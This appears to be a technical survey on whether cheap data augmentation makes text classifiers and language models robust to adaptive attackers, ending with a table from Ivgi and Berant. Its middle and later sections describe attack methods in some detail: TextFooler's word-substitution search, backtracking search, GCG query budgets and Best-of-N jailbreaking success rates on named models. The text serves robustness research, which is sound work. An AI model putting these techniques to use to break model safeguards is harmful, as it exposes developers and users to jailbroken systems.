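# Does cheap data augmentation protect language models against adaptive attackers?

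## Augmentation, attackers and how robustness is measured

Data augmentation enlarges a training set by adding altered copies of its examples with their original labels. For text, making these copies can take very little effort. A short program swaps words for synonyms or drops a few of them, or a language model rewords the sentence. Developers took up the technique to raise accuracy where labelled data is scarce. It also looks like a defence, since training on many wordings of a sentence ought to make a model harder to mislead with a new one. How well it works as a defence may depend on whether an attacker chooses the new wording.

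Random synonym replacement swaps words chosen by chance. Given the film review "Perfect performance by the actor", it might replace "actor" with "performer". The copy goes into the training data of a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. It is still labelled positive, and nobody checks how the classifier handles it. An attacker tries replacements, watches the output and keeps whichever one makes the classifier wrong. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced a software library for such attacks, shows one search against a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The search changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the output went from 99% positive to 100% negative. Random replacement using the same list of synonyms could have made the same swap.

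### Cheap augmentation

The best-known recipe for random edits is EDA, short for "easy data augmentation", which Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, put together for text classifiers. For each new copy of a training sentence the program picks one of four operations:

- synonym replacement: pick $n$ words at random, leaving out function words such as "the", and replace each with a random synonym;
- random insertion: take a synonym of a random word in the sentence and put it somewhere at random, $n$ times over;
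- random swap: exchange the positions of two random words, $n$ times over;
- random deletion: drop each word with probability $p$.

The number of changes is proportional to the sentence length $l$, with $n = \alpha l$, and the deletion probability is $p = \alpha$, so one parameter sets the strength of all four operations. In a 20-word sentence, $\alpha = 0.1$ means two changed words. A second parameter, $n_{aug}$, is the number of copies made of each sentence. Wei and Zou recommend $\alpha = 0.05$ and 16 copies for a training set of 500 sentences, and $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 copies for 5,000 or more. Much higher values of $\alpha$ backfire, because a sentence that has lost half its words may no longer mean anything.

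Wei and Zou used EDA to improve accuracy on small datasets. Across five classification tasks and two kinds of small neural network, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points with 500 training sentences and 0.8 points with the full data. With EDA and half the data, the models reached 88.6% accuracy, slightly above the 88.3% they reached with all the data and no augmentation. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for models already trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT.

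Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, re-tested EDA on the same five tasks, with their own split into training and test data, and got worse results. EDA raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 76.8% with 500 training sentences but lowered it at every larger size, including from 87.9% to 86.3% on the full data. These tests used 16 copies of every sentence, four times what Wei and Zou advise for large training sets, which may explain part of the loss. With a single copy per sentence, EDA brought no gain on BERT. Neither Wei and Zou nor Karimi and colleagues attacked their models, so their results measure ordinary test accuracy and give no evidence on whether EDA helps or hurts against attackers.

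Paraphrase augmentation rewords the whole sentence. An early method, back-translation, translates a sentence into another language and then back into English, which usually changes the phrasing. Karimi and colleagues credit it to 2016 work on machine translation by Rico Sennrich and colleagues. Today a language model can write the paraphrases directly. In safety training, the reworded text is often a harmful request, and the label that stays fixed is a refusal.

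### The attack space and two training goals

Measuring robustness requires first deciding which alterations an attacker may make. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call the set of altered inputs open to the attacker the attack space $S(x)$ of an input $x$, and require every input in it to keep the correct label of $x$. In their experiments, $S(x)$ contains every text made by replacing at most $D = \lceil d \cdot |x| \rceil$ words of $x$ with dictionary synonyms, where $|x|$ is the length of the text and $d$ is commonly 0.1 or 0.2. A filter removes synonyms that do not fit the context, such as "similar" for the verb "like".

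The filter matters because a loose one can let through replacements that change the correct label. Ivgi and Berant found that the attack space of TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, included replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. A classifier that changes its output after that replacement has not made a mistake. Ivgi and Berant tightened the filter and ran a user study to check that the remaining changes preserve the label.

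Attackers can do more than swap synonyms. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks on text by the unit that the attacker changes: characters (typos, added spaces), words, or whole sentences, which includes paraphrase. The range of possible attacks on a chatbot has no natural limit, because the attacker can wrap a harmful request in any text as long as an answer would still serve the harmful goal.

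With $S(x)$ fixed, the two things a developer might train for fit on one line each. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write them for small numerical changes to an input such as an image. For text they become:

$$\text{average case:}\qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim r(x)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{worst case:}\qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\;\max_{x' \in S(x)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

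Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from $y$. The augmentation program draws its altered copies from the distribution $r(x)$. Both goals average over the examples $(x,y)$. They differ only inside the brackets, where augmentation takes the mean loss over random changes and the worst-case goal takes the largest loss anywhere in the attack space.

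Augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training because it estimates the mean loss over $S(x)$ rather than the maximum. A program can estimate the mean by drawing a few altered copies of each example, which doesn't require running the model. Finding the maximum requires searching $S(x)$ for each example while the model's weights change during training, and for neural networks this search is a hard optimisation problem. Adversarial training therefore approximates the maximum by training on the most damaging altered input that a particular attack finds.

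Augmentation lowers the average loss over $r(x)$, while the attacker searches for the maximum loss over $S(x)$. Lowering the average need not lower the maximum, since the average can be small even when the maximum is large, so whether augmentation protects a model depends on how far the maximum falls in practice. That may depend largely on how much $r(x)$ and $S(x)$ overlap. An attacker who only swaps synonyms is at least searching among the kinds of changes the model trained on, but one who adds typos or rewrites the whole request may be searching among changes that augmentation never covered.

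### What the attacker knows and can spend

A claim of robustness needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attack space covers the attacker's capabilities. For knowledge, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. A range of gray-box cases lies between them.

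For language models Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use three levels of access:

| The attacker sees | What this allows |
|---|---|
| The weights | Computing gradients, which indicate what changes to the input should raise the loss |
| Output scores (the probabilities of labels or next words) | Ranking candidate changes by how far each one moves the scores |
| Answers only | Trying a change and seeing whether the final answer differs |

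Less access slows the search but doesn't necessarily stop it. The usual measure of effort is the query budget, the number of times the attacker may run the model while looking for one failing input. Ivgi and Berant allow 2,000 queries per example when they evaluate a classifier. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. Attacks on language models can take far more. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a gradient-based attack from 2023, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

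Nasr and colleagues place no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. This is the right standard for testing whether a defence works at all. A company that limits how often each user can query its model might reasonably care about smaller attack budgets too, but a robustness figure then means little unless the budget is stated with it.

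Security researchers such as Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not the method. For augmentation, this means assuming that the attacker knows the model trained on synonym swaps, and roughly how many, and plans the attack accordingly.

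An attacker of this kind is adaptive. A static test, by contrast, runs the model against a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence existed. Those attacks worked against earlier models, and a defence can block all of them but still fail against similar ones. Running a well-known attack program with its default settings is only a little better, because its designers tuned it to other defences. Even developers who sincerely try to adapt attacks to their own defence can miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation by their developers, and circumvented every one using already well-known techniques. They concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

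### The measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right on every input in the attack space. One failing variant is enough to lose the example:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f_\theta(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \in S(x_i) \,\big]$$

The attack space of the original $x_i$ includes $x_i$ itself. For a 19-word review with $d = 0.1$, the attacker may change two words. If each word had eight synonyms, $S(x)$ would hold about 11,000 texts, and a computer could check them all. For a 200-word review, the attacker may change twenty words, and $S(x)$ would hold more than $10^{45}$ texts.

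Nobody can check that many, and random sampling is a poor substitute. If a system fails on one input in a billion, Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. So testers run an attack and count the examples that survive. The count can only err in one direction. When the attack finds a failing input, the example certainly is not robust; when it finds none, the example may be robust or the search may have been too weak. Any real attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. (A mathematical proof that no variant of an example fails can supply a lower bound.)

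Ivgi and Berant give an example of a greedy attack missing inputs that would fool a classifier. At each step, the attack makes the swap that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. In their example, the best first swap lowers it to 0.60, and no further swap from there gets it under 0.5, where the label would flip. Two inputs do flip the label, at 0.40 and 0.45, but reaching them requires a first swap that lowers the probability only to 0.65. A test using the greedy attack would therefore record this review as robust.

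Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a stronger attack to reduce the score of PixelDefend, a 2017 defence for image classifiers, from 75% under its original evaluation to below 10%. They also explain why this error differs from the ordinary noise in a test score. Accuracy on a random test set is as likely to be too high as too low, and a larger test set shrinks the error, whereas a weak attack always overstates robustness, however many examples the tester adds.

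Attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. For classifiers, it usually leaves out inputs the model already got wrong. A worked example in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* starts from 200 film reviews, of which a small neural network classified 157 correctly, or 78.5%. An attack that alters characters flipped 128 of the 157, for a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews still classified correctly, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Finding a failing input took 32.7 queries on average.

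An attacker targeting a language model typically wants a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. Attack success rates are harder to interpret in this setting. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the rate counts goals achieved, and that testers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. One attack scored 89% using the best of 392 answers per request, while the other scored 31% using a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 plain requests to a small version of Llama 2 without any attack. They sampled 50 answers to each at a high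 randomness setting and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, which judged success somewhat differently, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model.

Measuring an attack's success rate also requires a judge, usually another model, to decide whether each answer is harmful. Suppose that an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models. If the judge catches 76% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the measured rate is $0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 46\%$. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%, although the two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the real case of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, which had a distinctive way of responding safely that two automatic judges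 often scored as harmful.

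## Why resisting random noise does not imply resisting a chosen change

Augmentation trains a model on random changes, but an attacker chooses the change. For a linear classifier, the simplest kind of model, a short calculation gives the exact difference between the effects of random and chosen changes. The inputs in this calculation are lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and the random change is Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. A similar gap exists for text, where it can be calculated by counting.

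### A linear classifier in Gaussian noise

A linear classifier multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and picks one of two labels from the sign of the total, $w \cdot x + b$. The inputs with a total of zero form a flat boundary between the labels. Suppose the classifier labels an input $x_0$ correctly, and $x_0$ lies at distance $D$ from the boundary. The shortest path from $x_0$ to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector $w$, and any step longer than $D$ in that direction changes the label.

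Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, to each of the $d$ numbers. Most of this noise has no effect, because moving parallel to the boundary leaves the total unchanged. Only the component that points at the boundary matters. That component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $d$ is, and the noise causes an error when it exceeds $D$. If $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies of $x_0$ that the classifier gets wrong, then

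$$\mu = \Pr[\sigma Z > D] = \Phi(-D/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $Z$ is a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that $Z$ falls below $t$. The inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the value of $t$ for a given probability. The formula needs a minus sign because $\Phi^{-1}$ is negative for error rates below one half. The calculation also assumes that the noise never changes the correct label.

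The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the noise, which is typically close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $D = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The noise has a length of about 30, thirty times the distance to the boundary, but it causes an error only when $Z$ exceeds $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$, which happens about once in 2,300 draws (0.04%). A step just longer than 1 in the right direction succeeds every time, and that direction is easy to find. An attacker with the weights can read it from them, and one who sees only the total can work out every weight with 10,001 queries by changing one number at a time.

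Under the formula, $D$ grows if training on noise lowers $\mu$ while $\sigma$ stays the same, but it grows very slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only moves the boundary from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$. In the example, doubling the distance from 1 to 2 would mean cutting the error rate from 0.04% to about $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$. A developer would have to draw some 76 billion noisy copies of the input to expect one error at that rate. Training with stronger noise looks more promising, since a classifier that kept the 0.04% error rate at $\sigma = 0.6$ would have a boundary twice as far away.

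### The square-root rule

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes with the shortest distance that changes the label. They proved that for linear classifiers the random distance is longer by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, up to constants, with high probability, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions the factor is about 100. A classifier can therefore resist large random changes to an input even when a small chosen change would alter its label.

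They also studied an attacker who can search only a random set of $m$ directions out of $d$. The shortest failing step is then longer than the unrestricted one by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. In the running example, an attacker who can search 100 random directions out of 10,000 needs a step of length 10. That is ten times the minimum, but searching just 1% of the directions has cut the step to around a tenth of what a single random direction requires.

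Real neural networks have curved boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues measured this curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on its tighter side, and proved that the rule still roughly holds if the radius is large enough. This condition is strict, since for a single random direction the radius must be at least $5d$ times the distance to the boundary. Still, their estimates closely matched measurements on image classifiers of the time, which suggests that the boundaries were nearly flat near the data. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that changes only a few of the input's numbers.

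### What noise training bought image classifiers

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) recommended Gaussian augmentation as a defence, partly because drawing random noise takes almost no computation compared with generating attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason to expect it to work at least a little. It argued that errors in random noise and adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error) have the same cause, which is a region of inputs around each image that the model gets wrong. Random noise occasionally lands in that region, while an attacker searches for its nearest point.

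To test this, they took image classifiers and found, for each test image, the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors. They then ran a gradient-based attack to find the nearest error they could. For most images, the noise level and the distance to that error were related roughly as the linear formula predicts. On this view, adversarial examples need no special explanation. A linear model that fails on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ has an error at distance 0.23. Noise at that level has a length of 5.54 on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with 3,072 numbers per image.

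A theorem about Gaussian distributions extends the argument beyond linear models. If any model gets a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no curved boundary can do better at the same error rate. However, the theorem covers only attacks that start from noisy images and does not establish how close the nearest error is to the clean original.

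One model that Ford and colleagues examined had one kind of robustness without the other. Adversarial training had made this classifier of handwritten digits resistant to small chosen changes, but in Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ it scored 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that was far from flat. The shared cause therefore seems to describe many image classifiers in 2019 well, but it doesn't have to hold for every model.

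Ford and colleagues describe the improvement in adversarial robustness from noise training as moderate. Adversarial training improved it more. Both methods raised the noise level a model could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for a different network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper also tests a stronger kind of noise training, in which a second network learns the noise distribution that causes the most errors while the classifier trains against it. The first attack below could change an image by a total length of 0.12. The second could change every pixel value by up to 0.001, on a scale from 0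 to 1.

| Training | Median length of Gaussian noise that causes an error | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under first attack | Accuracy under second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned worst-case noise | 136.7 | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | not given | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

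Gaussian augmentation nearly doubled the noise that the model tolerated and added 8 to 10 points of accuracy under attack, without reducing ordinary accuracy. That is a real gain for a method that takes so little compute. But the adversarially trained model kept nearly all of its accuracy under both attacks, while the noise-trained model lost about a third under the first and well over half under the second. Adversarial training did reduce ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

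The learned noise is the most informative case because it almost doubled noise tolerance again but barely changed accuracy under attack. Under the square-root rule, that accuracy should have risen much more. The network's inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, so dividing the noise lengths by $\sqrt{150{,}000} \approx 390$ gives a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest error: 0.10 for ordinary training, 0.19 for Gaussian noise and 0.35 for learned noise. With errors typically 0.35 away, an attack of length 0.12 should seldom succeed, but it still made the model misclassify about a third of the images it had classified correctly. One likely reason is that the second network searched for the worst *distribution* of noise and drew the noise for each pixel independently, so the noise couldn't line up with the direction in which a particular image was easiest to misclassify.

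Gaussian noise on images is close to the best case for augmentation, because the noise has a component in every direction, including the attacker's, and a developer can generate unlimited fresh samples. Even so, the gains fell well short of strong protection, which by the formula requires an error rate in noise close to zero. One of Ford and colleagues' models, trained on CIFAR-10 with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$, classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another model, trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies for about 40% of test images. If the decision boundary near such an image is roughly flat, there is a misclassified image within a distance of about 0.31.

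Training on noise also did little to help models handle changes unlike noise, and sometimes made them worse at it. When Ford and colleagues sharply altered the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, without trying to fool the models, an ordinary model classified 85.7% of them correctly, and one trained on mild Gaussian noise classified 19.4%. Other image augmentations also have a mixed record against attackers. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) re-tested five methods and found that they improved adversarial robustness only when combined with classical augmentations such as flipping and rotating, and could reduce it when used alone.

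### How many augmented points guarantee a margin

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how many augmented copies it would take to close the gap. They started with linear classifiers and training data that some flat boundary separates perfectly. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, so a margin of 1 means that no change shorter than 1 can turn any training example into an error. They asked what margin augmentation *guarantees* if training may return any boundary that gets all the original and augmented points right. This standard is harsh because it ignores any tendency of the training method to pick good boundaries.

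In $d$ dimensions, guaranteeing a margin takes at least $d+1$ augmented points. With fewer, some boundary fits all the data and still touches a training example. Exactly $d+1$ points can be enough to achieve the best possible margin, but placing them requires knowing the best boundary, and augmentation would be unnecessary if it were known. Ordinary augmentation instead puts each new point near an existing example. For some datasets, it then needs at least as many new points as there are examples to guarantee a margin.

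Random noise needs far more. Suppose each augmented point lies at a distance $r$ from a training example, in a random direction, and there are $A$ such points in total. Rajput and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{guaranteed margin} \;\le\; r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln A + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 10,000 dimensions, a million augmented points and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about $0.06\,r$. Raising it to $0.5\,r$ would take more than $10^{540}$ points. This is because, as in the noise calculation above, a random step in many dimensions almost never points at the boundary. If the noise is about as long as the margin the developer wants, the number of copies must grow exponentially with $d$.

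Longer noise needs far fewer copies of each example. Let $\gamma^*$ be the best possible margin and $N$ the number of copies per example. When the noise length $r$ is somewhat below $\gamma^*\sqrt{d/\ln N}$, a flat boundary can still separate the noisy data, and about $d^2$ copies per example guarantee a constant fraction of $\gamma^*$. That number grows only polynomially in $d$, but for $d = 10{,}000$ it is already 100 million. With that many copies and noise about 16 times as long as the best margin, the theorem guarantees around 18% of that margin.

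Noise can be too long to help. In an example with two training points, one from each class, Rajput and colleagues showed that if the noise is longer than about $15\sqrt{d}$ times the best margin, the classes mix and almost certainly no flat boundary separates them. This limits the strategy of using stronger noise, which looked promising in the linear formula.

Similar results hold for a broader family of classifiers that give the same label to everything between nearby training points with the same label. For some datasets, ensuring a margin then takes about $d+1$ points for every training example, even if the points are well placed. These results don't prove that augmentation fails in practice, and the networks that Rusak and colleagues trained gained some robustness from far fewer copies. But Rajput and colleagues show that fitting a large number of noisy copies perfectly is, by itself,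 very weak evidence of a margin.

### The same gap with words

An attacker on a text classifier can replace words, but can't take a tiny step in an arbitrary direction. Suppose a text has 20 replaceable words, each with four options (the original word and three synonyms). The attacker can then choose from $4^{20}$ texts, or about $10^{12}$. Suppose also that the classifier fails only when eight particular substitutions are all present, regardless of the other twelve words. Picking one of the four options at random for every word produces all eight substitutions with probability $(1/4)^8$, or 1 in 65,536.

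A search can be far quicker than random sampling. Suppose the classifier's score for the correct label is 7.5 points above the threshold at which the label flips, each of the eight substitutions lowers it by 1, and the other substitutions leave it unchanged. An attacker who sees the score tries the three synonyms for each word one at a time, which takes 60 queries, and then combines the ones that lowered it. The combined text scores 0.5 points below the threshold. A random draw contains two of the eight substitutions on average, which leaves the score 5.5 points above the threshold. The classifier therefore performs well on average under random substitutions, even though an attacker can find a failing text in about 60 queries.

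This search works because each substitution lowers the score by the same amount whatever the other words are, so an attacker can test substitutions separately. If the score instead stayed flat until all eight substitutions were in place, testing single words would reveal nothing, and random guessing would succeed about once in 65,536 draws. Many cases probably fall in between. If some substitutions work only in pairs, the attacker can test every pair with 1,710 queries. Testing every group of three takes 30,780. A greedy search, which always keeps the best single change, can also miss a successful combination, as in Ivgi and Berant's example of a review that a greedy attack wrongly left as robust.

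An attacker who sees only the final label faces a similar difficulty even when the effects add up, because no single substitution flips the label. Hiding the scores can therefore make an attack considerably harder. But the text that the model misclassifies still exists, and an attacker who found it another way would still succeed.

In this example, a set of sixteen copies of the text, each with random options for all 20 words, would have about a 1 in 4,100 chance of including the failing combination. EDA at the recommended strength would never produce it, since it changes only two words in a 20-word sentence. But augmentation may help without producing the combination. When the effects add up, each harmful substitution also does a little damage on its own, and each appears many times in the random copies across a training set. If training halved each effect, the eight together would lower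 the score by only 4 points, and the attack would fail. Additive effects therefore help both the attacker and augmentation. In the combination-lock case, random copies teach the model next to nothing about the failure, and the attacker also has trouble finding it. Experiments with random and searched substitutions are needed to determine how this balances out in real classifiers.

### Repeated attempts

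Even an attacker who can't search can keep trying. If every random alteration succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$P(N) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. If augmentation cuts $p$ tenfold, to 0.0001, that chance falls to 9.5%, but an attacker who can make 10,000 tries is back at 63%. Lowering the average failure rate multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs, so its value depends on how many attempts the developer can prevent.

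Repeated random alteration, in effect cheap data augmentation, works as an attack on language models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 159 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any copy drew a harmful answer. The success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% on GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was only 0.6% when each request was sent once without alteration, and 41% with 100 altered copies. Sending the same unaltered request repeatedly succeeded much less often, so the alterations mattered.

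Real requests differ in how hard they are to break, which affects how the measured success rate grows with the number of tries $N$. If request $b$ has success probability $p_b$ on each try, the measured rate is the average of $1 - (1-p_b)^N$ over all requests. Suppose half the requests have $p_b = 0.01$ and half have $p_b = 0.00001$. After 1,000 tries, nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second half have been broken, for an overall rate of about 50%. Using the average probability of 0.005 for every request would give 99%. The hardest requests therefore determine how the rate grows when $N$ is large.

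Hughes and colleagues found that the curve looks like a power law, $-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of tries and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. When success is common, the left-hand side is close to the failure rate, so every tenfold increase in tries divides the remaining failures by roughly the same factor. For text, fits to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

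In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether success follows a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) sets out the competing positions. Feng and colleagues assume that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This implies an exact power law, which they use to predict the results of 1,000 tries from 100. Halder and colleagues report a power law that changes to exponential decay at large $N$, so each further try removes a constant share of the remaining failures. Biroli argues that there is no fixed power law. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent keeps rising with $N$.

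Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests for the main comparisons. On one Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli then fitted the rival formulas to 100 altered copies of each request and compared their predictions for up to 10,000 copies. On two Qwen models, Biroli's formula misjudged the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta version was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

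Biroli also attributes the exponential stretch to the hardest request in the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the remaining failure rate follows $(1-p)^N$ for that one request. Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential stretch began later as the subsets grew, which is good evidence that the size of the test set caused it in these experiments. Larger models may behave differently, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text rather than to the text, although a check with character-level changes gave the same overall pattern. The exponent rose with either of the two automatic judges, but the choice of judge had a large effect on the success rates. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of one judge's harmful verdicts and with 79% of the other's.

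The dispute matters to a developer who tests a model with a few hundred attempts and wants to know what an attacker could do with many thousands. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to so few attempts will make the model look safer than it is. None of these curves applies to an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Biroli's formula assumes that every altered copy comes from the same random process, so it does not cover step-by-step attacks such as GCG.

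## Random and searched word substitutions as training data

In the counting example, random copies could help a classifier if each harmful substitution did some damage on its own, but not if the damage appeared only when several were combined. Ivgi and Berant tested whether random copies help real classifiers. They trained the same models separately on random and searched substitutions from one attack space, then attacked all of them with the same searches.

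### How a substitution search works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler, the attack that changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", to need only a classifier's output scores. It works in four steps:

1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. It then works through the words in order of that effect, skipping function words.
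2. List replacements. For the current word, it takes up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It drops any with a different part of speech, and any that change the text too much according to a separate model of sentence similarity.
3. Try them. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and queries the classifier. If some candidates change the label, the search ends with the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.
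4. Keep the worst. If no candidate changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and goes back to step 2 with the next word.

The ranking keeps the search short. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed about 13 words per review and used 1,134 queries on average. On one-sentence reviews averaging 20 words, it needed only 166 queries to cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%.

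TextFooler never revises a replacement, but Ivgi and Berant's best-first search can backtrack. It keeps the altered texts it has scored and always continues from the one where the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability. When further substitutions in that text don't help, it can return to an earlier one, which lets it find the misclassified inputs that a greedy attack missed in their example. To save queries, it first picks a position and then a synonym. An average IMDB review in their data has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so one step takes about 100 queries instead of 350.

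Measured robustness depended heavily on whether the attack could backtrack. In Ivgi and Berant's filtered attack space, with 2,000 queries per review, an ordinarily trained IMDB classifier was 70.2% accurate against TextFooler and 49.9% accurate against best-first search, which can backtrack. They report a robust accuracy of 41.2%, the share of reviews the classifier got right under both attacks.

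### Four ways to make training copies

A developer can pick altered copies at random or by search, and can make them once before training or keep making new ones against the current model. Ivgi and Berant tried all four combinations:

- Random offline: before training, draw up to 12 random copies of each text from the attack space, without running the classifier.
- Searched offline: train a classifier, attack each training text once, then train a new classifier on the original texts and the attacked ones.
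- Random online: at every training step, draw 1,000 random copies of each text, run the current classifier on all of them, and train on the most damaging one.
- Searched online: at every training step, search with up to 1,000 queries per text, and train on the most damaging copy found.

Only random offline copies count as low-compute augmentation, because the other methods run the classifier to find which copies worsen its predictions. The online methods also left half of every training batch unaltered.

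Ivgi and Berant used three tasks: SST-2 (short passages from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs). BERT classified the reviews, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, answered the questions. In BoolQ, the attacker could change the paragraph, except for content words that also appeared in the question. The table gives robust accuracy against TextFooler and best-first search combined, and training time on IMDB as a multiple of ordinary training time.

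| Training copies | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB | Training time (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 1× |
| 12 random, offline | 84.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 11.5× |
| Searched, offline | 84.6% | 62.3% | 54.3% | 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 random, online | 84.9% | 66.0% | 68.5% | 249× |
| Searched, online | 85.3% | 68.7% | 78.9% | 271× |

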